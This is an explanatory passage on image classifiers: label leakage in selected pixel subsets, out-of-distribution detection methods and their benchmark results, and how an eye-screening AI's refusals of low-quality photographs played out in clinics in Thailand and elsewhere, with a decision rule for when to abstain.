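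This argument has a gap, because the choice of pixels can itself reveal the label. To choose the pixels of a test image, the search uses a network that has already labelled the full photograph, and it keeps the pixels that favour that label. If the search always kept pixels on the left for "ship" and on the right for "frog", a new network could score highly from the positions alone, even if the colours carried no information about the label. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) calls this label leakage, meaning that knowing which method selected the features changes the probability of a label.

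The researchers' own figures point to leakage. They trained each type of network on pixels that another type had chosen:

| Network that chose the pixels | Its accuracy on full photographs | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The accuracy of a new network depends almost entirely on which network chose its pixels. ResNet20, the smallest of the three, is more accurate on the 5 percent of each photograph's pixels that ResNet18 chose than on whole photographs. The most likely reason is that the chosen pixels contain information about ResNet18's answer.

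In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured how much the positions of selected pixels reveal about an image's class. They trained a network on maps that showed which CIFAR-10 pixels a method had selected, but not their colours. The network reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for full images. They used selection methods other than sufficient input subsets, so the figure for those subsets could be higher or lower.

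Random pixels don't have this problem, because their positions don't depend on the photograph. A ResNet18 trained and tested on a random 5 percent of the pixels was right 51 percent of the time, about five times as often as guessing. On ImageNet, Inception v3 got 64.5 percent right with a random 10 percent of the pixels, 71.4 percent with a chosen 10 percent and 77.2 percent with full photographs. A sparse set of pixels therefore carries a lot of information about the label. The four human participants may have missed some of it because they saw no labelled examples, while the new networks trained on a whole dataset of them.

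The retraining doesn't establish that the original networks used the same patterns in full photographs. A network trained on the chosen dots classified only 21 percent of full photographs correctly, and Carter and colleagues acknowledge that it may rely on different features.

### Larger networks and another kind of search

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) repeated the exercise on 15 ImageNet networks with a different search. The search masks large blocks first, divides the useful ones into smaller blocks, and ranks pixels by how much they contribute to the label. The average subset ranged from 5 percent of the image for a large ConvNeXt to 25 percent for an older Inception network. A transformer with a billion parameters needed 5.4 percent. Larger and more accurate networks therefore still show the behaviour, and most of them needed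 less of the image than the older ones.

The sizes depend on the method. Inception v3 needed 24 percent of the image in this study but 9 percent in the earlier one, even though the new search required only that the label remain the top choice, at any confidence. Under the definition in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), a subset must retain a stated fraction of the original confidence, which could make such results easier to compare.

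The two studies also differ on errors. Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets for misclassified photographs than for correctly classified ones, and took this as a sign that overinterpretation causes mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that wrong labels required 2.6 percentage points more of the image than correct ones. Because these results conflict, the size of a subset is not a dependable warning that a label is wrong.

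### Evidence that holds for one collection of photographs

A pattern can predict a label if the two appear together often enough in a dataset, even if the pattern isn't part of the labelled object. People usually want evidence from the object itself. Suppose 1,000 training photographs contain bamboo and 950 of them are labelled "giant panda". If a network is shown only bamboo, 95 percent confidence in "giant panda" is justified, provided the photograph comes from the same source as the training data. If it comes from a garden centre, the answer will almost certainly be wrong. Ordinary testing doesn't expose this reliance on bamboo, because the test photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs. Carter and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which appeared in pictures of spots that dermatologists already suspected.

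So an input that looks meaningless to people can still carry useful information, since an ideal observer who knew the dataset's statistics could often label it. Training a network to be unsure about inputs that people find meaningless, as Feng and colleagues did with reduced questions, may discard evidence that is valid for data from the original source. Whether this is worthwhile depends on where the network's future inputs will come from.

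Input dropout, which masks a random fifth of the pixels in both training and test images, has a similar trade-off. With it, ResNet18 needed larger subsets of pixels, and its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 95.2 to 94.2 percent. Its accuracy on photographs with blur, noise and other corruptions rose from 75.1 to 80.4 percent.

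## Objects from classes the model was never taught

Suppose someone carefully draws a fox, with pointed ears, a narrow snout and a bushy tail, for a network trained on the Quick, Draw! dataset. The dataset's 345 labels include "dog", "cat" and "squirrel" but not "fox", so the network can at best return a similar animal. Extra strokes could make the error worse by raising the network's confidence in "dog".

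A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them, even though it resembles neither. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Training rewards only features that help to separate cats from dogs. If pointed shapes are a good sign of a cat, an aeroplane's tail fin may activate the same feature. Wings and engines might show that the aeroplane is neither animal, but the network had no need to learn features for them.

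Researchers have proposed dozens of out-of-distribution (OOD) scores to detect such objects. Most work on an already trained network and use its logits, features or both.

### Confidence, energy and distance

The oldest of the common scores is confidence itself, which this literature calls the maximum softmax probability:

MSP = maxₖ softmax(zₖ)

Here zₖ is the logit of label k. The score measures how clearly one label beats the others, and a low value counts as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

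The energy score uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write it as a log-sum-exp:

energy score = ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The energy score, which is the log-sum-exp of the logits, measures the total support for all the labels. Some papers put a minus sign in front of it, so that low energy means a familiar input. Softmax gives every label 33 percent for an input with logits (4, 4, 4) and also for one with logits (0, 0, 0), but the log-sum-exp is 4 + ln 3, or 5.10, for the first and ln 3, or 1.10, for the second. The first input might be a picture with strong signs of three different objects, and the second a picture with no signs of any. Energy can therefore be used to separate conflicting evidence from absent evidence when softmax confidence is the same for both.

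The Mahalanobis distance skips the logits and measures how far the input's features are from those of a typical training example:

D² = min꜀ (h − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ꜀)

In this formula, h is the input's list of features, μ꜀ is the average list for label c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies within a label and which features vary together. If the features vary independently, the formula amounts to dividing each feature's difference from its average by that feature's standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up.

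The invented recogniser for bicycles, eyeglasses and ladders shows how the three scores can disagree. Suppose the average bicycle has a circle feature of 2 and a bar feature of 2, the average ladder has 0 and 2, and every drawing in the table is closer to one of these two averages than to the average for eyeglasses. Both features have a standard deviation of 0.5 and vary independently.

| Drawing | Confidence | Log-sum-exp | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
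|---|---|---|---|
| Finished bicycle | 0.867 | 4.14 | 0 |
| One short line | 0.422 | 1.26 | 10.2 |
| Hay cart | 0.950 | 6.05 | 8.0 |

The hay cart scores as the most familiar of the three drawings on both confidence and energy, because it has even more wheels and planks than a bicycle and so gives "bicycle" more support. Only its distance marks it as unfamiliar. If the features follow a bell curve, 95 percent of real bicycles have a squared distance below 6, so a threshold of 6 would reject the cart.

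The result depends on the covariance, though. If larger bicycle drawings tend to have more of both features, so that the two have a correlation of 0.8, the cart's squared distance falls to 4.4 and the model accepts it as a large bicycle.

The energy score also has a weakness, because the usual training penalty depends only on the softmax outputs. Adding 3 to every logit for a drawing leaves the penalty unchanged but raises the log-sum-exp by 3. Two networks could therefore assign the same confidence to every drawing and still rank the drawings differently by energy. The score works only to the extent that familiar objects happen to produce higher logits. They often do, because unfamiliar objects tend to lack the features the network learned.

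### OpenMax

Open-set recognition is the task of labelling familiar objects and rejecting all others. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, which tested the rejection of fooling images, introduced a replacement for softmax called OpenMax. It adds an "unknown" label without needing any examples of unknown objects:

1. For each label, average the logits of the training examples that the network classified correctly.
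2. Measure how far those examples lie from their average, and fit a statistical curve to the largest distances.
3. For a new input, use the curve to turn its distance from a label's average into a probability that it is an outlier for that label.
4. Take the same share away from the label's logit, give it to "unknown", and apply softmax to the longer list.

The hay cart has logits of 6, 3 and 0. Suppose the curve gives it an 80 percent chance of being an outlier among bicycles, and only the top label is adjusted. "Bicycle" keeps 1.2 of its 6 points and "unknown" gets the other 4.8. Softmax then gives "unknown" 83 percent. For a real bicycle with an outlier probability of 5 percent, "bicycle" would keep 3.8 of its 4 points and still get 82 percent.

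Like the Mahalanobis distance, OpenMax depends on the unfamiliar object being far from the class average. If a fox produced the same logits as an average dog, OpenMax would still label it a dog.

### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure changes the training instead. The developers collect pictures that belong to none of the labels and penalise the network for having a preference about them:

total penalty = penalty on labelled examples + α × penalty on outliers

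The target for an outlier is an even split between all labels, and α sets the weight of the outlier penalty. With three labels, the penalty on the hay cart's current output would be 3.05. An even split would lower it to 1.10, the minimum.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-18 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with α at 0.5. It improved the detection of most kinds of unfamiliar object, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percent on new versions of familiar objects, such as corrupted photographs or images of the same classes from another collection. A network trained to give low confidence to many unusual images may also give low confidence to a blurred photograph of a dog, which it should recognise.

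Giving outliers their own label has the weakness Valdenegro-Toro expected. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly labelled bottles and cans "other", but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

### Results on near and far objects

Benchmarks usually divide unfamiliar data into near and far. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the photographs of other objects in CIFAR-100 are near, and handwritten digits or house numbers are far. Park and colleagues point out that for ImageNet, the widely used OpenOOD benchmark divided the datasets by how hard each was to detect. Scores on its near datasets are therefore low partly because the datasets that were harder to detect were labeled near.

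The table gives recent results from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), and *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026). NINCO and SSB-hard are near datasets of objects outside ImageNet's labels, and ImageNet-200 is a version of ImageNet with 200 labels.

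| Familiar data | Network | Detector | AUROC, near data | AUROC, far data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | EVA02-L-448 | Best of 21 for each dataset | 0.967 (NINCO) | 0.998 (iNaturalist plants) |
| ImageNet-1k | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Comparison with names of other objects | 0.842 (NINCO) | 0.967 (Textures) |
| ImageNet-200 | DINOv3 ViT-L | Mahalanobis distance, no labels | 0.908 (NINCO), 0.865 (SSB-hard) | |
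| CIFAR-10 | DINOv3 ViT-L | Mahalanobis distance, no labels | 0.970 (CIFAR-100) | 0.983 (house numbers) |
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Comparison with names of other objects | 0.918 (CIFAR-100) | 1.000 (handwritten digits) |

These figures are high, but the first row somewhat overstates how well detection would work in practice, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector for each dataset after seeing the results, and a developer has to pick one beforehand.

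An AUROC of 0.967 also leaves many errors. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar photographs, the best detector for EVA02-L-448 accepted 17 percent of the NINCO images. If 100 of 10,000 photographs showed unfamiliar objects, the detector would reject 83 of them along with 495 familiar photographs, so only about one rejection in seven would be correct.

The choice of score matters more with older networks. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists average far-data AUROCs of 0.852 for confidence, 0.895 for energy, 0.893 for OpenMax and 0.743 for the Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance varied widely between datasets, from 0.898 on textures to 0.637 on photographs from iNaturalist.

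Energy doesn't outperform confidence on every network either. In OpenOOD results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, which Park and colleagues reproduce, energy and confidence have nearly the same AUROC, 0.900 and 0.898, averaged over near and far data. But at the usual threshold, energy let through 48 percent of the unfamiliar images, compared with 37 percent for confidence.

Combining scores sometimes helps. In *COMBOOD*, Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026) added a Mahalanobis score to one based on the nearest training examples, and the sum beat the nearest-neighbour score alone in most tests. Li and colleagues added confidence to the Mahalanobis distance, which helped on textures for some networks but gave no clear gain on the other two datasets.

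### Detecting a new object or a new dataset

Unfamiliar test images usually come from a different collection than the familiar ones, so they may differ in camera, cropping or compression as well as in subject. A detector can score well by picking up differences that have nothing to do with the subject.

Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided much of this by looking for unfamiliar objects inside ImageNet itself. Its validation set contains labelling errors, including pictures of things that no ImageNet label fits. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". Trained annotators checked 2,597 doubtful images and kept 655 that showed no ImageNet object and whose true class they could name. On these images, the best AUROC for EVA02-L-448 fell to 0.842, and the detector with the fewest errors at the usual threshold accepted 65 percent of them as familiar.

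The shared source doesn't fully explain the difference from NINCO. People originally mislabelled these pictures as an ImageNet class, and more than half show a close relative of that class. This makes them a fair test of hard cases, but they are probably too difficult to show how models handle typical ones.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured the effect of the source dataset more directly. Detectors fitted with the help of OOD examples are usually tested on other images from the same OOD dataset. Lee and Kang compared that test with one on a dataset not used in the fitting.

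| Familiar data | Detector | Tested on the OOD dataset used for fitting | Tested on a new OOD dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | No fitting to OOD data | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| ImageNet-1k | Linear fit to the features | 0.989 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-100 | No fitting to OOD data | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| CIFAR-100 | Linear fit to the features | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector is worse than the unfitted one at detecting anything new, even though it appears far better. It has mostly learned to recognise one dataset. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset, which is common practice, did not cause this problem.

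Mistakes in building a benchmark can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The "unfamiliar" documents were memos, a class the network had been trained on, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911.

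### The argument that the scores measure something else

Li and colleagues think that better scores and cleaner benchmarks won't solve the underlying problem. An OOD detector should determine whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Confidence and energy instead depend on how strongly the network supports its labels, and the Mahalanobis distance depends on how unusual the features are. Inputs with weak label support or unusual features are often OOD, but not always, and training a classifier only on familiar classes doesn't require it to learn features that would separate those classes from everything else.

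Their clearest experiment uses a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95 percent of test images from those classes correctly. When the researchers showed it dogs, the features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The model had only been trained to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks, which doesn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs.

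In another experiment, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled many dogs "truck", about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. This suggests that such errors can occur even when the new object doesn't resemble a known class the way dogs resemble cats.

ImageNet networks, which have far more labels, also often accept unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues tested 14 of them on three out-of-distribution datasets, with the threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar images. Using softmax confidence, the networks accepted 66.5 percent of the unfamiliar images on average. On photographs of striped textures, every logit-based score they tried did about as well as guessing.

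Scores can also mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several labelled objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, so the network appropriately spreads its probability across their classes. Although these photographs come from the same source as the training data, logit-based scores separated them from unfamiliar objects with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

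To test how well the features could separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, the researchers trained a linear classifier on features from both. They call it an oracle because a real detector wouldn't have the unfamiliar images to train on, and they count its errors as irreducible. For their largest network, a DINOv2 model trained on internet-scale data, the irreducible error was still over 5 percent on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

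Most of the remaining gap came from irrelevant features. When the researchers kept only the feature combinations that were best for detecting a given OOD dataset, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist photographs, so developers can't know which features to keep unless they know what kinds of OOD inputs the model will receive.

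Li and colleagues argue that better estimates of epistemic uncertainty don't fix this. Methods for estimating it keep a range of plausible networks and measure how much they disagree. With more training data from the known classes, the range narrows and the networks disagree less, even about an aeroplane shown to a cat-and-dog classifier. In a small experiment with three classes, detection of unfamiliar objects got worse as the researchers added data from the known classes.

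### Replies and later evidence

Balachandran responds directly to the argument and largely supports it. In 19 settings without the memo error, a classifier given the right labels separated unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. Detectors without labels didn't match it, though some came fairly close. On the corrected memo test, for example, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.937 and the classifier 0.985. Balachandran calls the finding complementary to that of Li and colleagues, since a faulty benchmark can be repaired, but changing the score can't add a missing feature.

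Given what Lee and Kang found, an oracle trained on one OOD dataset and tested on more images from it may be recognising the dataset, so part of the gap between the oracle and real detectors may have nothing to do with new objects. The oracle is also linear, so a detector that combines features nonlinearly might separate some images that the oracle can't. "Irreducible" is therefore too strong a word for the oracle's errors.

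A stronger approach uses networks that have learned from much more than the familiar classes. Barkley and colleagues used DINOv3 networks, which were trained without labels on a huge collection of images, and did not adjust them to the task. They fitted a single Mahalanobis distance to the features of all the familiar images together. With 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data, the AUROC on NINCO rose from 0.700 for the small network to 0.800 for the medium one and 0.908 for the large one. A much more elaborate detector did worse than this distance on the small network and about as well on the large one, which suggests that the features matter more than the choice of detector.

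This fits the original argument better than it may seem to, because a network trained only on cats and trucks need not learn features that identify dogs, whereas DINOv3's training data very probably included many dogs. Li and colleagues recommend broad pretraining, although they don't think it removes the problem. They also found that detection improved sharply for networks whose earlier training included the collection that supplied the "unfamiliar" test objects. EVA02-L-448 had such training, so its AUROC of 0.962 on ImageNet-OOD partly reflects performance on objects it had already been taught.

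Rozumnyi and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model can have useful features and not use them. They tested models that match images to names, and gave each model the names of other objects in addition to the 1,000 ImageNet names. An image's score is the ImageNet names' share of its total similarity to all the names. The table shows how many of the 655 hard images were wrongly accepted by SigLIP2-g, one of the best of these models.

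| Extra names given to the model | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 71.8% |
| General dictionary words | 68.9% |
| Close relatives of each ImageNet label, written by a language model | 51.3% |
| The correct names of the unfamiliar objects | 6.0% |

The model could evidently tell a Denison barb from an electric ray once "Denison barb" was on the list. The last row shows that the list was the main obstacle here, although the method isn't a usable detector because nobody has the correct names in advance. If someone draws a fox for a recogniser of this kind, adding "fox" to the list might be enough for it to recognise the drawing.

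There is also some evidence that developers can choose a detector without OOD data. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) used the geometry of a network's features on the training data, such as how tightly each class clusters, to predict a shortlist of scores that would suit the network. They fitted the prediction on one type of network and applied it to another. The shortfall from the best possible choice was 55 to 80 percent smaller than when the best single score was used everywhere. But they counted only the best score on each shortlist, and a developer would still have to choose from that list.

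Li and colleagues are right that these scores can't come with a guarantee, because a detector that has only familiar data must make assumptions about what else it might encounter. Their claim that the approach is fundamentally flawed seems too strong for current networks. A system that catches 83 percent of the objects in NINCO is useful for many purposes, as long as its users don't treat its score as the probability that an object is new.

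### An ambiguous line is not a new object

A network can be unsure which label fits an input even when the input closely resembles its training data. Suppose a network has learned from thousands of unfinished drawings, so that an opening stroke that is just a plain line is among its most familiar inputs. With the invented figures used earlier for the 345 labels, its correct confidence in "line" is about 5 percent. Any sensible confidence threshold would wrongly reject the stroke as out-of-distribution (OOD), because it would treat doubt about the label as evidence that the stroke is unlike the training data.

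The energy score won't necessarily do better, because training on these strokes determines the differences between the logits but not their overall level. The Mahalanobis distance uses one average per label. The average ladder lies somewhere between first strokes and finished ladders, so a plain line may be far from every average even though the training data contain many lines. A detector that compares the stroke with its nearest training examples would find many close matches and correctly accept it.

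Even an ideal detector could infer little from the line about whether the finished drawing will match one of the model's labels. Suppose 10 percent of players are drawing things that have no label, such as foxes, and they begin with a plain line as often as everyone else. After a plain line, the chance that the drawing has no label is still 10 percent. The system should wait for another stroke, which might turn the line into a ladder or the back of a fox.

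### Why density models favour plain images

A more direct approach is to train a density model, without labels, to assign high probability to images like those in its training data, and then treat low-probability images as unfamiliar. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues showed that this can fail badly. A model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to its own training images, and an image of one uniform colour scored higher still.

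A model that gives an image a probability p could in principle store it in −log₂ p bits, so a higher likelihood means a shorter file. Most of the bits describe fine detail, and a pixel in a smooth area is easy to predict from its neighbours whatever the picture shows. Suppose a house-number image needs 200 extra bits because its subject is unfamiliar, but its smoother surfaces save one bit per value. With 3,072 values, the same number as a CIFAR-10 photograph, it would still take 2,872 fewer bits than the photograph, so the model would give it a higher likelihood.

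An image can also have high density without being typical. If each of the 3,072 values in a noise image is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, the most probable image is all zeros, a flat grey, yet practically no image drawn this way looks like it. The distance from zero is nearly always close to √3,072, or about 55. Barkley and colleagues describe these images as lying in a thin shell, called the typical set, and the flat grey lies outside it.

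Nalisnick and colleagues therefore proposed testing whether an input's likelihood is typical, so that a likelihood can be too high as well as too low. Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on what one chooses to measure. The flat grey image, for example, is very unusual in its distance from zero, but its average pixel value is exactly as expected.

Serrà and colleagues corrected for the plainness of the image instead. They compressed each image with an ordinary program, such as one that makes PNG files, and subtracted the compressed size from the number of bits under the model:

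score = bits under the model − bits after ordinary compression

A high score means the model does badly for an image of that complexity. In an invented example, a familiar photograph might need 3.4 bits per value under the model and 5.0 after compression, for a score of −1.6. An image of a house number might need 2.4 and 2.8, scoring −0.4, and a blank image might need 0.6 and almost nothing, scoring about 0.6. Likelihood alone would rank the blank image as the most familiar of the three, but the corrected score ranks it as the least familiar.

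The correction helps less when familiar and unfamiliar images are equally complex, as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs are. In a comparison compiled by Barkley and colleagues, most pixel-based methods had AUROCs between about 0.5 and 0.6 on that pair. The typicality test reached 0.870 on house numbers but 0.548 on CIFAR-100.

Newer image generators haven't removed the problem. In the same comparison, the likelihood from a diffusion model, the kind used in many current image generators, had an AUROC of 0.091 for house numbers against CIFAR-10, so it ranked pairs of images, one from each set, the wrong way round about nine times in ten. Li and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well on iNaturalist photographs but failed on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately from noisy versions despite never having trained on them.

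They also argue that even a perfect density model would be the wrong way to detect OOD inputs. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an input is OOD depends on how likely it is under both the familiar and the unfamiliar distribution. In their example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring by the true familiar density gives an AUROC of 0.855, because −2 and 2 get the same score. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, assigns lower density to larger values and reaches 0.921. It does better only because the unfamiliar values lie on the right, and if they were centred on −2, its AUROC would be 0.079.

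The most successful change has been to model features instead of pixels. Barkley and colleagues did this with a simple density model, a single Mahalanobis distance fitted to features from the large DINOv3 network. It separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.983 and from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.970. Fine pixel detail matters much less in this approach because the network has already reduced the image to features that reflect its content.

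## Eye photographs a screening system refuses to grade

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early, so screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes. Google built a neural network that looks for signs of the disease in these photographs. Unlike the drawing game, which guesses at almost anything, this system could refuse to grade a photograph. In Thai clinics it refused often enough to cause trouble for nurses and patients.

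### The Thai clinics

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, of whom 200 are retinal specialists. Half of these doctors practise in Bangkok, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, while most of the patients live at least 100 kilometres from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually work. Nurses therefore take the photographs and send them to a specialist elsewhere. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) found in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* that nurses typically emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks and got the results one or two weeks later. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reported that the whole process could take up to ten weeks.

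Google's eye-screening system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90 percent. Its developers had trained it on high-quality photographs and set it to reject any that fell below a quality threshold. Beede and colleagues watched nurses use it at 11 clinics over eight months. The system rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' photographs.

Lighting was one reason the system refused photographs. The Thai nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. The camera photographs the retina through the pupil, so a narrow pupil can leave parts of the picture dark. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* (Srinivasan, Surya and colleagues, 2022) lists minimum pupil sizes of about 3.5 to 4 millimetres for cameras in Thailand's national programme when nurses don't use dilating drops. Pupils narrow in bright light. For a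 later study in India, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) sealed the windows of the examination rooms and had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes before photographing them.

Many of the rejected photographs were probably poor by any standard. Srinivasan and colleagues found that 20.9 percent of 19,408 photographs taken in the same national programme before this deployment were ungradable. The share ranged from 6 percent for one camera to 43 percent for another, though the patients also differed between cameras. The highest-resolution camera, at 18 megapixels, had 22 percent, so resolution alone didn't determine the share.

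When the system rejected a photograph, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought the rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing pictures. The system also needed an internet connection. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reported that each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, and one nurse said that her clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

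The researchers responded by having eye specialists review each ungradable photograph together with the patient's medical records and refer the patient only if necessary, which required no change to the network. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, wrote that the new procedure reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety.

A larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), followed 7,651 patients at nine sites and found that the system worked well on the photographs it graded. The system detected 91.4 percent of the sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 percent for the regional specialists who checked the same photographs, and had a similar rate of false alarms. The clinics referred 31.5 percent of patients, but that figure combines referrals for disease, ungradable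 photographs and poor eyesight, so it can't be compared with the earlier rejection rate.

### Refusals in later studies

Google's system, now called ARDA (automated retinal disease assessment), has screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports on a sample of 4,537 photographs, one per patient. The system labeled 20.9 percent of them ungradable for retinopathy, while ophthalmologists labeled 13.1 percent ungradable. It therefore refused to grade at least 351 photographs that the ophthalmologists could read, even though the clinics took up to three photographs of each eye and used dilating drops if none was good enough.

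The system refused 32.5 percent of photographs from people over 60 and 14.9 percent from everyone else. Brant and colleagues suspect that clouded lenses and pupils that don't open fully explain the difference.

*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports that this American system had even more trouble in a German diabetes hospital. The study allowed neither pupil-dilating drops nor a second attempt after a refusal. The system refused the photographs of 26.1 percent of the 875 patients, and another 10.5 percent had no usable set of photographs. Only 32 percent of patients with a pupil under 3 millimetres got a diagnosis. The photographer's practice also affected refusals. A medical student learning to use the camera had 46.9 percent of cases refused on the first day and none on the fourth, but 18.8 percent after a break of more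 than six months.

*Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (Sam, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Liberia that used a phone-based camera, which checks each photograph while the patient is still seated. If the quality was too low, the optometrist tried up to twice more. Of the 1,357 people in the main analysis, 159 had no eye that human graders could assess. The researchers had already excluded 232 others, mostly with dense cataracts, because they could not get a usable photograph. Together these groups make up about a quarter of the adults who enrolled. Among the 80 people who already knew they had diabetes, 35 percent had no gradable eye.

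Refusal rates can be low. In *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy*, all 1,996 photographs were taken without drops, on one model of camera and under constant lighting, and 99.8 percent were gradable. But *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* describes a study in which only 69 percent of photographs were good enough, even with a dark room and a trained technician.

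A very low refusal rate can be a bad sign. The system that Duggal and colleagues installed at an Indian health centre refused only four of 686 eyes, while human graders found 50 ungradable. Its quality check caught only 8 percent of those 50 and missed all 21 that had cataracts.

An ungradable photograph is not evidence that the eye is healthy, nor is it strong evidence of serious disease. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports on 3,567 people whose first photographs were ungradable. At their next screening, 61.6 percent had no retinopathy, 10.0 percent had it, and 28.4 percent were still ungradable. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* found that 799 American patients who had a full eye examination after an ungradable photograph did not have a substantially higher rate of sight-threatening disease than other patients.

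### Chow's rule

Whether a system should refuse a photograph depends on how likely its answer is to be right and on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and abstaining earns 0, the payoffs Kang and colleagues used in their abstention experiment. If the top label has a probability p of being right, the average payoff from answering is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−4) = 5p − 4

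The average score for answering is above zero only when p, the system's chance of being right, is above 0.8, so the system should answer in those cases and otherwise abstain. An answer earns 0.5 points on average when p is 0.9 and loses 0.5 when p is 0.7.

With a gain g for a right answer, a loss l for a wrong one and a payoff a for abstaining, the same steps give:

answer when p > (l + a) / (g + l)

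| Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstaining | Answer only above |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| +1 | −4 | 0 | 80% |
| +1 | −19 | 0 | 95% |
| +1 | −4 | −1 | 60% |
| +1 | −4 | +0.5 | 90% |

The last two rows are relevant to the Thai clinics. When a refusal sends someone on a long trip, abstaining does some harm, and the system should accept more of the doubtful photographs. If a specialist can review the refused photographs without the patient having to travel, abstaining may be beneficial, and a stricter threshold makes sense. The right threshold for the network therefore depends partly on how the clinics handle refusals.

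The benefit of a refusal also depends on whether the patient attends the referral, because for someone who never does, the result is much the same as no screening. In Liberia, 218 of the 739 people referred for poor photographs or other eye problems attended. Duggal and colleagues referred 64 people after screening and could confirm that nine saw an ophthalmologist. The most common reason for not going was the harvest.

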